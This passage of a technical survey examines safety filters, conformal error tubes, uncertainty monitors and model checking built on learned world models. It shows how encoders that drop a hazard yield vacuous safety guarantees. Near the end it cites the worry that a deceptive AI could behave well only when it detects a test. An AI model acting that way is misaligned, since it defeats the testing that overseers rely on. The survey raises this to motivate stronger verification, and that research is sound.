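The maze result comes from one environment and one world model. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, found a related failure in a driving simulator, but at a different point in the model. They trained a world model with an additional output that predicted whether an obstacle was present. Just after the model encoded a camera image, this output distinguished scenes with an obstacle from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.85. In this case, adding labels to the world model's training did make the encoder represent the obstacle.

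The information faded when the model predicted ahead without new images. The AUROC fell to 0.79 after one step and 0.71 after 15. The car avoided no obstacles unless the simulator supplied their coordinates. The planner measured its uncertainty by the disagreement among five predictors. The disagreement had an AUROC of only 0.52 for detecting obstacles, because all five predictors lost the information in the same way.

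Part of the decline may be an artefact, because Kwon and colleagues trained the obstacle output on encoded states but applied it to predicted ones. They also trained only one model. The result still matters for the choice of filter, because a filter that searches predicted futures for hazards could fail even if its encoder passed the scene-pair test. The filters in the maze do not depend on predicted states, since they classify the current latent state and the proposed action.

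### Specifying a hazard with a picture

The filters described so far learn a fixed set of hazards from labels. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a user specify a hazard after training by supplying an image of the outcome to avoid. In their experiment, a real robot arm sweeps small objects across a table, and the image shows the objects in a forbidden area.

The world model encodes this image and the current observation. A small network called a projector, trained on labelled examples, then maps both latent states to new vectors whose similarity reflects closeness to failure. The system compares these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system treats the current state as a failure. Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on pairs of images that should count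 as similar.

The filter also has to predict failures, so they train a value function that takes the encoded hazard image as an additional input. During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the hazard. In one test, they supplied an image of a forbidden area lying between two areas for which they had trained separate filters. Their method detected the new hazard, but none of the separate filters did.

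In a simulated driving task, the backup policy kept the car safe from 92.4% of safe starting states with the projector and 83.6% without it. Removing the projector also lowered balanced accuracy from 0.942 to 0.755. However, when the value function received only projected vectors, the share of safe runs fell to 50.4% because the projection had dropped information such as the car's heading.

The projector works on the world model's latent state, so it cannot recover information about a hazard that this state omits. Suppose a user of the maze robot supplies an image of the ball touching the block. The planner's encoder gives this image almost the same latent state as one with the ball in the same place and the block elsewhere. Unless the projector amplifies tiny differences, the similarity between the two projected states is close to 1. The filter would then keep the ball away from that spot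 in every episode, but it would not recognize the block anywhere else.

Calibration would not correct this error. If the calibration pairs showed the ball touching the block in different parts of the maze, the threshold would have to be loose enough to count most of those places as similar. The filter would then keep the ball out of much of the maze, whether or not the block was there.

Before relying on the filter, a user could test for the problem by supplying a second image with only the hazard removed. If the filter still classifies this image as a failure, it has learned to avoid something other than the hazard. The test does not cover images unlike those in the world model's training data, and Agrawal and colleagues leave hazards that produce such images to future work.

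## Error bounds on latent predictions and what they cover

The filters in the maze check one action at a time. A planner that looks further ahead has to rely on predicted latent states, which can be slightly wrong. One way to allow for these errors is to measure them on recorded data, calculate how far they could push the robot off its plan, and accept only plans that stay safe even then. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLS², a controller that works this way. It plans from camera images alone, and a theorem bounds how often the latent state leaves its predicted range.

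### From a camera image to a tube

The encoder compresses each image to between 5 and 48 numbers, depending on the task. A single image does not show velocity, so the latent state also includes the change since the previous image. The latent dynamics learn to predict five steps ahead from their own predictions, so errors that build up over several steps raise the training loss. On Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the planner reached 83.5% of its goals. This fell to 24.5% when the dynamics were trained on single steps, and to 1% when the predictor used a short history instead of the change since the previous image.

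The next step is to measure the remaining error. For a recorded transition from latent state *s* to *s*<sup>+</sup> under action *a*, the error is

*e* = *s*<sup>+</sup> − *f*(*s*, *a*)

where *f* is the latent dynamics. Some directions are harder to predict than others, so Nath and colleagues use half of the calibration data to estimate a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the typical size and direction of the errors. Each transition in the other half gets the score

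*r* = *e*<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>*e*

which is the squared length of the error relative to typical errors. Conformal calibration sets a threshold *q*, and all errors with a score of at most *q* form an ellipsoid. It is long in directions where the model is often wrong and short where it is accurate.

A classifier then learns from equal numbers of safe and violating images to give each latent state a score, which is positive if the state looks safe. Calibration on held-out violations raises the passing score from zero to a threshold *η*, so that only a chosen share of violations should pass. Plans must also stay inside a second ellipsoid that contains 90% of the latent states in the calibration data, which keeps the planner near familiar states.

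Finally, the controller works out how the errors could add up. Suppose the latent state is a single number and the next state is *s* + *a*, plus an error of at most 0.1. If the robot carries out ten planned actions without correction, it can end up 10 × 0.1 = 1 away from the plan. SLS² avoids this by planning corrections along with the actions, using a method called system level synthesis. If each action also cancels half of the current deviation, the deviation never exceeds

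0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.2

Every state within a latent distance of 0.2 from the plan has to pass the classifier. If the classifier's score changes by at most 3 per unit of latent distance, a score of at least *η* + 3 × 0.2 = *η* + 0.6 at every planned state is enough to guarantee this.

### Dividing a failure allowance among the steps

A single error outside the ellipsoid can take the robot out of the tube, so the bound has to hold at every step. Suppose an engineer allows a 10% chance of failure over a plan of ten steps. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the chances for each step, so each step may fail with a probability of 0.1/10 = 1%. With *n* calibration transitions, the threshold *q* is the score in position

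*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − 0.01)⌉

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For *n* = 99, *k* is 99, so *q* is the highest score. For *n* = 98, *k* is still 99, but there is no 99th score. The method then sets *q* to infinity, and no plan can pass. The engineer therefore needs at least 99 transitions, or 199 for a plan of twenty steps.

The theorem guarantees that the latent state then stays in the tube for the whole plan with a probability of at least 90% if errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors and the corrections work for every error in the ellipsoid. In practice, the tube comes from a linear approximation of the latent dynamics around the plan, and the ellipsoid does not account for the approximation error.

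Nath and colleagues set each threshold using at least 40,000 transitions, far more than 99. They report error levels of 0.1 for two tasks and 0.4 for a third, a rope task, but don't specify whether these apply to each step or to a whole plan. If 0.4 applies to a plan, the tube holds with a probability of at least 60%. If it applies to each of ten steps, the error levels sum to 4 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The robot also replans after each action, and even an error level of 1% per step adds up to 100% over a 100-step task.

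### An arm, a cube and a rope

The safety tests used three simulated tasks, with 35 random starts and goals for each. In Reacher, the arm must not fold its second link back into a forbidden range of angles. In Cube, a robot arm must move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres. In Rope, two arms carry a rope over a barrier shaped like a speed bump. The table gives the percentage of runs that stayed safe, followed by the percentage that stayed safe and reached the goal.

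| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100 / 100 | 94 / 94 | 100 / 89 |
| Without the tube | 100 / 97 | 31 / 28 | 69 / 61 |
| Without the tube or the limit to familiar states | 100 / 97 | 25 / 22 | 78 / 69 |
| Latent reachability filter | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 |
| Penalty for leaving safe training data | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 57 / 57 |
| No safety constraint | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 54 / 54 |

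The tube made the largest difference. Without it, the planner still used the classifier but left no margin for prediction errors, and it broke the height limit in most Cube runs. Restricting the planner to familiar states had no clear effect on its own. The reachability filter, adapted from the method of Nakamura and colleagues, was less safe on the rope task than no filter.

Zero violations in 35 runs is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. The controller also takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per decision, whereas the training data for Cube and Rope contain a frame every 0.05 seconds.

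Nath and colleagues also tried the rope task on real hardware. Two arms mounted 1.5 metres apart stretched a rope to match a goal image within 40 steps, and in another trial they moved it forward. The planner used colour images from one camera. It had no safety constraints and no tube, so the test shows that the latent model can work with real images but provides no evidence about the safety guarantee.

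### What each part does with a merged hazard

In the cart example, the encoder keeps only the cart's position and the latent model is exact, so every calibration error is zero. The ellipsoid shrinks to a point and the tube to a line, which gives the planner as much freedom as the method allows. Discarding information about a hazard can narrow the tube, because the model has less to predict.

Staying within familiar states would not help either, because a track with a crate on it has the same latent state as a clear one. The theorem holds even in the run that crushes the glass, because the latent state never leaves the tube.

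Only the classifier connects the latent state to the physical hazard, because its training images have safety labels. But images of the dock give the same latent state whether the glass is whole or crushed, so they also get the same score *c*. The training loss for one image of each kind is

max(0, *m* − *c*) + max(0, *m* + *c*) = 2*m*

for any *c* between −*m* and *m*, where *m* is a margin that the designer chooses. Training therefore doesn't determine the score. If it comes out negative, the planner never drives to the dock.

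If the score is 0.2, every held-out image of crushed glass also scores 0.2, and calibration sets *η* to 0.2. The published rule accepts a score of at least *η*, so the dock still passes, and a tube of zero width adds no margin. Requiring a score strictly above *η* would fix this, but the planner would then reject the dock even when the track is clear. Exact ties are unlikely with real images, but no threshold can separate the two cases. As with the block in the maze, calibration can also let a merged hazard through if that hazard makes up a small enough share of all violations.

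The three tasks do not test for this problem. Their obstacles never move, so a violation depends only on the position of the arm or the rope. The model already needs that information to predict the effects of actions. A barrier whose position changed between runs would be a harder test.

### Errors on the states a planner prefers

Exchangeability is doubtful because the calibration transitions came from the same recorded runs that trained the world model. A model's errors are usually smaller on its training data than on new data, so the ellipsoid may be too small.

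The planner can also make a rare case common, as with the wet wheels on the ramp. Suppose 1% of the recorded transitions involve a slack rope, which the model predicts badly, and the ellipsoid covers only the other 99%. If the lowest-cost plan keeps the rope slack throughout, the error exceeds the bound at every step. Limiting the planner to familiar states might not exclude this plan, because the limit restricts the latent states but not the actions taken in them. Tian and colleagues found that adversarial plans can look familiar too.

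### Avoiding transitions on which models disagree

A filter can also estimate how reliable each prediction is while the robot operates. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show why this matters with a world model trained on images of a simulated car. The training data included no drives into one of two hazardous areas. When the model predicted such a drive, it showed the car jumping to a safe position outside the area, so a filter that relied on this prediction would accept the drive.

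Their filter, UNISafe, adds five to ten networks that also predict the next latent state. They start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where training data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. Each network returns a normal distribution, and the disagreement *u* is the entropy of the average of these distributions minus the average of their entropies. If all the networks return the same distribution, *u* is zero, however wide that distribution is.

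UNISafe treats high disagreement as a failure by replacing the safety margin *ℓ*(*z*) with

min{*ℓ*(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*)}

where *ε* is a threshold and *κ* a positive constant. Suppose a state looks safe, with a margin of 0.8, but the disagreement is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5. With *κ* = 1, the new margin is −0.2. The value function then learns to avoid this transition as it would a collision, and the backup policy learns to stay where the networks agree. If even the backup action produces high disagreement, the robot can stop and ask for help.

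In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent reachability filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting noise as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

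UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter, but it replaced many more actions. On a real robot, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

Conformal calibration sets *ε* from familiar runs, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not how many wrong predictions go unnoticed. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be wrong even about familiar transitions.

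Merged states are especially hard for this method. Suppose the encoder has dropped an obstacle, so the same action from the same latent state sometimes moves the robot forward and sometimes leaves it stuck. All the networks learn from the same mixture of outcomes and can settle on the same wide distribution. Their disagreement is then close to zero, and UNISafe treats the variation as harmless noise. The version in the last row of the table would count it as uncertainty, but more than a quarter of its runs did not finish.

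### Widening the safety margin after an error

The filter that Cao and Bansal propose in *When World Models Lie* responds to observed errors instead, by judging safety from the worst latent state within a certain radius of the prediction. The radius depends on recent errors, through a target share *α*<sub>*t*</sub> of errors that may fall outside it. In the experiments, this share changes after each step by

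*α*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *α*<sub>*t*</sub> + 0.05(0.2 − *miss*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *miss*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the share by 0.04, which widens the radius, and any other step raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. A fixed upper limit, calibrated on recorded runs, keeps the filter from considering latent states too far from the prediction.

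Cao and Bansal prove a bound on the share of misses. With the settings from their simulated arm, the share over *T* steps is at most

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/*T*

with a probability of at least 95%. For 100 steps, this allows misses on 47% of them, and for fewer than 25 steps it allows misses on all of them. The bound also concerns latent errors, not accidents, and the paper offers no formal safety guarantee.

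The experiments are better evidence for the method. In one, a simulated car crossed a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's networks had all learned the normal speed, so their predictions differed no more on the patch than elsewhere. The car hit an obstacle. With the new filter, the prediction error rose as soon as the car reached the patch, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

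In another simulation, a robot arm carried a globe past a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. Their own filter completed the task most often.

They also ran 480 tests on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The filters had to correct recorded throws that had missed, without making successful ones miss. When images arrived ten steps late (about two-thirds of a second), their filter corrected twice as many throws as the best competing filter.

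The slippery patch gave the filter time to react, but a single wrong prediction just before an accident would not. Merged states can even make the filter less conservative, because it starts each run with the largest permitted radius and shrinks it as predictions prove accurate. In the cart example the predictions are always accurate, so on a long enough track the radius would shrink to zero before the cart reached the crate.

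### How well uncertainty tracks error

Disagreement is useful for long predictions only if it stays high while the prediction is wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested this on Dreamer-style world models for four simulated tasks, including a walking robot and a cart with a pole. They ran 50-step predictions from familiar and unfamiliar latent states, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones.

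The position error grew whether predictions started from familiar or unfamiliar states. Disagreement between the networks stayed low throughout for familiar starting states, while for unfamiliar ones it started high but soon fell to the same low level. Plots of the latent states suggest that it fell because the predictions drifted back toward regions with plenty of training data, where the networks agree, although Berger and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. The model was then predicting a familiar situation that the robot was not in. It also overestimated reward, probably because the familiar regions contained successful behaviour.

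UNISafe is partly protected from this because its value function keeps the worst margin along a predicted future. High disagreement at the first step is therefore enough for a rejection, even if later steps look ordinary. But when the prediction starts from a familiar state and errors accumulate slowly, disagreement may never become high.

Hansen and Wang (2026) report more encouraging results in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures the distance between the new latent state and the original. The second measures how much a prediction changes during the final stages of its computation, and the third compares predictions made from different random noise. After they adjusted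 for the amount of motion in the scene, each signal correlated with prediction error at about 0.8 across 9,000 held-out sequences.

The signals were also good at identifying tasks on which the model's predictions were no better than repeating the last frame, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, but the amount of motion alone reached 0.93. The signals were better than motion at identifying tasks on which the model ignored the actions, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80. These scores compare whole tasks, while a safety filter has to recognize a bad prediction at a particular moment.

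Hansen and Wang argue that the errors come mainly from gaps in the training data, and some of their results show that these gaps can affect the encoder. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model could reconstruct the ball and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. They then collected 50 runs of random actions on each of ten new tasks. Retraining only the latent dynamics left the predicted images far worse than repeating the last frame, by 11.3 decibels on a standard measure of image quality. Retraining the encoder and decoder as well made the predictions 2.7 decibels better than repeating the last frame.

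### Errors that never reach the monitor

Any monitor that compares latent states treats the encoder's output as correct. *MEND* (2026), a method for detecting and correcting hallucinations, for example, defines them by holding the encoder fixed and comparing a predicted future with the environment's true transitions from the current latent state and action. By this definition, the cart's predictions are free of hallucination even when the glass breaks.

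Whether a monitor can detect a dropped hazard depends on whether the hazard later changes the latent state.

| Failure | Calibrated tube | Disagreement between networks | Observed prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is more slippery than in training | Covered only if calibration included such floors | Missed in the car experiment | Detected once the car slips |
| The action is unlike any in the training data | Not covered | Often detected in advance | Detected afterwards |
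| A dropped obstacle stops the robot | Covered only if calibration included such stops | Can look like noise | Detected on contact |
| A dropped hazard never changes the latent state | No error | No disagreement | No error |

The last row includes the crate of glass and the hidden coordinate that Mootz and colleagues used to prove that an exact latent model can give a false guarantee. Collecting more transitions or adding networks would not help in these cases.

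If the camera shows the hazard, comparing the decoded image with the camera image can reveal that the latent state has lost it. A decoder that receives only the cart's position draws the same track whether or not a crate is there, so at least one of its pictures will differ from the camera image. In Hansen and Wang's tests, image quality was 38 decibels on familiar tasks but 17 on new ones. A small crate would change the average much less than an unfamiliar maze does, and a difference in pixels does not show whether the missing detail matters for safety. If the camera image also lacks the information, as with the pan of wax, the comparison may find nothing.

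## Model checking on a finite latent model

Model checking covers every possible run of a model, whereas a latent tube covers one plan and a runtime monitor covers one run. This is feasible when the model has finitely many states. The resulting proof is about the model, and it applies to the machine only if the model's states still record the hazard and the model's transitions are close enough to the real ones.

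### Checking every run

A model checker needs a list of states, the states that can follow each one, and labels that record facts about them, such as "in the stairwell". Suppose a robot must never enter the stairwell. The checker starts with all states that have the label, adds every state that can lead to one of them in a single step, and repeats this until it finds no more. The procedure always ends because the number of states is finite. If the robot's starting state is not in the final set, no run of any length enters the stairwell.

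If transitions have probabilities, the checker can calculate the probability of reaching the stairwell from each state. It assigns 1 to the labelled states and 0 to all others, then repeatedly replaces each unlabelled state's number with the average of its successors' numbers, weighted by the transition probabilities. The numbers converge to the probabilities of reaching the stairwell.

When a requirement fails, the checker can return a run that violates it. But most tools give no such evidence for a pass, as Kupferman and Vardi (2003) point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. A pass can therefore hide an error in the model or in the requirement.

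### A saw that passes because no hand ever appears

Suppose a camera watches a saw, and the encoder records the saw's mode but not whether a hand is near the blade. An engineer gives each latent state the labels that apply to most of its logged images. Of the 1,000 logged images of the saw cutting, 10 show a hand, so the latent state "cutting" doesn't get the label "hand".

| Latent state | Labels | Possible next states |
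|---|---|---|
| Ready | none | Ready, Cutting |
| Cutting | none | Cutting, Ready, Stopped |
| Stopped | "stopped" | Stopped, Ready |

The requirement is that whenever a hand is near the blade, the saw has stopped by the next step:

AG(hand → AX stopped)

AG means "in every state of every run", and AX means "in every possible next state". Even if the real saw keeps cutting when a hand appears, the model passes the check, because no latent state has the label "hand" and so the condition never applies.

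Verification researchers call such a pass vacuous. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection as a search for requirements that hold and would still hold if they were stricter. They credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of requirements. Kupferman and Vardi extended it to more expressive requirements, and their method checks whether every part of a requirement affects the result.

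For the saw, the test replaces "stopped" with "false", which no state satisfies:

AG(hand → AX false)

Any reachable state with a hand would violate this, because every state has a successor. The model passes, so no reachable state has a hand, and "stopped" had no effect on the first result.

If the encoder kept information about the hand, "cutting" would split into two latent states, one with a hand and one without. The original requirement would then fail, and the checker could return a run in which the saw keeps cutting. If engineers repaired the saw, the original requirement would pass and the stricter one would fail, so the pass would no longer be vacuous.

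A vacuous pass can occur even if the encoder lost nothing. For example, a guard might keep hands away from the blade, so no hand should appear in the model. The test can also miss a loss. If the encoder kept gloved hands but dropped bare ones, the stricter requirement would fail because of the gloved hands, and the test would not detect that bare hands were missing.

The test is no help at all with the simplest safety requirement, that a hand is never near the blade:

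AG(not hand)

The three-state model also passes this test. Replacing "hand" with "true" gives a requirement that no model can satisfy, so the test counts "hand" as affecting the result. The pass is due entirely to the missing label, which the test does not detect. Requirements of this kind need a reliable method for assigning labels to the latent states.

### Learning a policy and a finite model together

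*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) builds such a route into the encoder. The method starts with a policy that a neural network has already learned in a continuous environment. From that policy's behaviour, it learns a finite Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next states with fixed probabilities. It also learns a simplified policy that chooses actions from the latent state. The guarantees apply only to this simplified policy, which then controls the machine.

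They improved the method in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023). The original policy acts in the environment, and the encoder turns each state into a string of bits. Training then reduces three kinds of error at once:

- the error in reconstructing states, actions and rewards from their latent versions
- the difference between the latent state that actually comes next and the model's prediction
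- the difference between the latent transitions in the original policy's data and those that the model produces when it runs the simplified policy by itself

The last of these makes the simplified policy behave like the original. The second and third use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If any two different latent states are a distance of 1 apart, this equals the total variation distance.

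The 2021 version was prone to collapse. In one test on CartPole, training without special precautions mapped every input to a single latent state that led only back to itself. The 2023 version did not collapse in its tests, and it produced simplified policies up to ten times faster.

### Copying the labels into the latent state

Both versions reserve some bits of the latent state for safety labels. A known function computes the labels from the physical state, and the encoder copies them into these bits. In CartPole, three of the nine latent bits are labels, for an unsafe cart position, an unsafe pole angle and the end of an episode. The other six are learned, so all physical states with the same labels map to at most 64 latent states.

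Copying labels into the latent state can make a merge of different states show up as a measurable error. In the cart example, the encoder gave the dock the same latent state whether the glass was whole or crushed, and the latent-model error was zero. A copied "glass broken" bit splits that latent state in two. The start still has one latent state, with or without a crate, because nothing is broken yet, but "drive" now leads from it to whole glass in 98 of the 100 logged drives and to crushed glass in the other 2.

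The best prediction is therefore 98% whole and 2% crushed. This is off by 0.02 for a drive on a clear track and by 0.98 for a drive into the crate. The average error is

0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.04

Without the copied bit, the model would predict no broken glass and have no error to report.

The method needs a function that computes the labels correctly. In the experiments, the environment supplied the position and angle as numbers. With a camera, the label would have to come from the image or, as with the pan of wax, from another sensor.

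### From the latent model to the real system

The bound that connects the two models comes from Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*. They proved it for expected reward, and Delgrange and colleagues extended it to the probability of reaching a labelled state. This probability is discounted, so a failure after *t* steps counts *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> as much as an immediate one.

Let *L* be the transition loss, the average total variation distance between the model's prediction and the distribution of the encoded next state. Let Δ be the average gap between the true discounted probability of failure and the one computed in the latent model. Both averages are over the states and actions that occur when the simplified policy runs for a long time.

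The gap has two sources. A wrong prediction of the next latent state changes the computed probability by at most *L* on average, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. From the true next state onward, the average gap is again at most Δ, because in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one. Both effects lie one step ahead, so the discount applies to them:

Δ ≤ *γ*(*L* + Δ)

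Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ *γL*/(1 − *γ*)

This argument depends on the copied labels because it assumes that the two models agree on which states are failures. A collapsed model with one unlabelled state would have a transition loss of zero and a computed failure probability of zero, even if the machine failed every time.

The average gap can also be small when the error in a rare state is large. An error of 1 on one visit in a hundred, and no error on the others, averages 0.01. In the cart example, the computed risk of 2% is off by 0.04 on average, but by 0.98 when the crate is there.

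There is also a bound for two individual states *x* and *x*′ with the same latent state. Their true failure probabilities differ by at most

(*γL*/(1 − *γ*)) × (1/*ξ*(*x*) + 1/*ξ*(*x*′))

where *ξ* is the share of time that the policy spends in a state. If that share is 1 in 10,000, the bound is at least 10,000 times the average one. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rarely visited states, which is where a well-trained policy's hazards are likely to be.

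Gelada and colleagues also prove a bound that holds in every state, but it uses the largest loss over all states and actions. They note that this loss is infeasible to measure in large tasks, where data from many regions are often unavailable. The average bound applies only to the policy that determined the average. A planner that uses the same latent model to find different actions would visit other states, as with the wet wheels on the ramp.

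### What the measured losses guarantee

Delgrange and colleagues estimate the loss by running the simplified policy. At each step, they look up the probability that the model gave to the latent state that actually came next, and subtract it from 1. The average of these numbers estimates an upper bound on *L*. To get within *ε* of that bound with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, they need

*T* ≥ ln(4/*δ*)/(2*ε*²)

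steps. For *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.005, the values they used in 2021, that is about 33,400 steps.

The table shows the 2023 results for five standard control tasks with two to eight physical variables. The definition of failure depends on the task, such as reaching an unsafe position or angle in CartPole or not reaching the goal in MountainCar. The discount factor is 0.99, so the last column is 99 times the loss.

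| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Computed failure probability (discounted) | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so a bound of 13 or more guarantees nothing. Checks with such bounds are vacuous in the second sense, correct but too loose to use. The bound becomes informative only when the loss is below 1/99, or about 0.0101. Even then, an estimation error of 0.01 in the loss adds 0.99 to the bound. Reducing that 0.99 to 0.05 would take about 13 million steps.

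A lower discount factor tightens the bound but gives later failures less weight. With *γ* = 0.5, the LunarLander bound would be 0.13 at the same loss, but a failure after ten steps would count for only a thousandth of an immediate one. Even with *γ* = 0.99, a failure certain to happen after 200 steps has a discounted probability of only 0.13. The values in the table are therefore discounted probabilities, not ordinary failure rates.

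The models may be much better than their bounds indicate, because the estimate counts genuine randomness as error. If the next latent state depends on a fair coin and the model correctly gives each outcome a probability of one half, the true loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge this effect.

The expected reward computed in the latent model differed from the average reward in the environment by between 0.04 (LunarLander) and 4.3 (Pendulum), on a scale from −50 to 50. This is encouraging for reward prediction, but a model can predict reward correctly and still get the hazard wrong, as the example of the two corridors shows.

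### Counting every doubtful state as unsafe

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) presents a method intended to prove that a system with a fixed controller reaches a goal region without entering an unsafe one. If a latent region passes the check, the guarantee applies to every physical state that maps to it, not just on average.

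They give up the idea that a latent state has a single successor. In one of their examples, the physical state has two numbers, which change as follows:

*x*<sup>+</sup> = *x* + *y*

*y*<sup>+</sup> = 0.1*x* − *y*

The encoder keeps only the sum, *z* = *x* + *y*, so the next latent state is *z*<sup>+</sup> = 1.1*x*. If *x* and *y* both lie between −1 and 1, a latent state of 1 is compatible with any *x* from 0 to 1, so the next latent state can be anything from 0 to 1.1. A model that predicted the average would miss most of these outcomes, so Reed and colleagues keep the whole set.

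This method divides the latent space into small cells. It records a transition from one cell to another whenever the first cell's set of possible successors, widened by an error bound, touches the second cell. A model checker then searches for cells from which every path reaches the goal safely.

They label a cell unsafe if any unsafe physical state might map to it, but label it part of the goal only if no state outside the goal can. A cell that merges a safe and a hazardous state is therefore unsafe, just as the cautious certificate in the cart example excluded the dock. The barrier theorem of Lutkus and colleagues also requires that no unsafe state maps into the certified set, but Reed and colleagues note that it gives no method for drawing the latent regions correctly.

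They restrict the encoder so that encoded regions can be drawn correctly. It has to be a convex function of its input, with weights and activation functions that keep each fiber connected. The outline of an encoded region then comes from the outline of the physical region. They sample points from an unsafe region, encode them, draw the smallest convex shape around the results, and widen it by a margin so that it contains the whole encoded region with a chosen probability. They used 500,000 samples. With two latent dimensions, quadrupling the number of samples roughly halves the margin.

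### Up to 26 variables

Reed and colleagues reduced every test system to two latent dimensions.

| System | Physical variables | Latent space verified | Time to build the finite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation that decays to rest | 3 | 100% | 8 minutes |
| The same with redundant measurements | 6 | 100% | 30 minutes |
| The same with an obstacle | 6 | 47% | 70 minutes |
| Robot with a range sensor | 26 | 48% | 104 minutes |

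Without the encoder, a check of the six-variable system took 51 minutes and could verify only states that were already in the goal.

The unverified half may still be safe, so a rejection by the checker is much weaker evidence than a pass. In the test with the obstacle, the checker classified some cells as certain to fail, but only about 40% of the runs from those cells hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal.

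A collapsed encoder makes this check impossible, rather than producing a false pass. When Reed and colleagues removed parts of the training loss, the latent space often shrank to a line or a point. Collapsed encoders had the two lowest losses in their comparison, although the losses did not all include the same terms.

Reed and colleagues report a confidence of at least 99.99%, which covers the sampling of the regions. The transitions depend on further assumptions, including a limit on how abruptly the dynamics can change and enough data to learn the sets of successors. The limit on abrupt change is hard to meet with the range sensor, because a reading jumps when its beam passes the edge of an obstacle. They cover each jump with a connected set of outcomes, which makes the check more conservative.

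The robot is also simpler than its 26 variables suggest. Two are its position and 24 are distance readings. Because the obstacles never move, the position determines the readings, so two latent numbers can in principle hold all the relevant information. As with the arm, the cube and the rope, the test includes no hazard that moves between runs.

Extending the method to cameras would take more computing power, since even a 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers. Images would also conflict with the method's requirement that each unsafe region be convex, meaning that any blend of two inputs in the region is also in the region. A box of positions around an obstacle meets this requirement. But if two images show a crate in different places on the track, their blend shows two half-transparent crates, which no real scene would produce.

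## Proposals to guarantee AI safety with a world model

The methods above protect one machine against hazards its engineers have listed. Two proposals apply the same approach to AI in general, including systems more capable than their human supervisors. Guaranteed safe AI would use a world model to prove that a system's actions stay within acceptable limits. Yann LeCun's objective-driven AI would require the planner to keep certain fixed "guardrail" costs low. Both proposals depend on the world model representing the hazard.

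### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in safety-critical AI. Testers can miss serious failures, and a deceptive system could behave well only when it detects a test. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

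They propose three components:

- The world model predicts what would happen in the world as a result of the AI's output. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, if feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes.
- The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability that someone gets hurt.
- The verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

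The AI can remain a black box because the verifier checks only what it does. But the proof is only as reliable as the world model. That model need not be learned, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for it by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table applies their grades to the case where the model is missing a hazard.

| Level | World model | Who could notice that a hazard is missing |
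|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Nobody, except by testing the whole system |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Testers who know the true physical state |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models | Scientists who check whether it gives enough weight to models they trust |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The auditors, who can read the variables |
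| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A proof checker, for anything the physical description includes |
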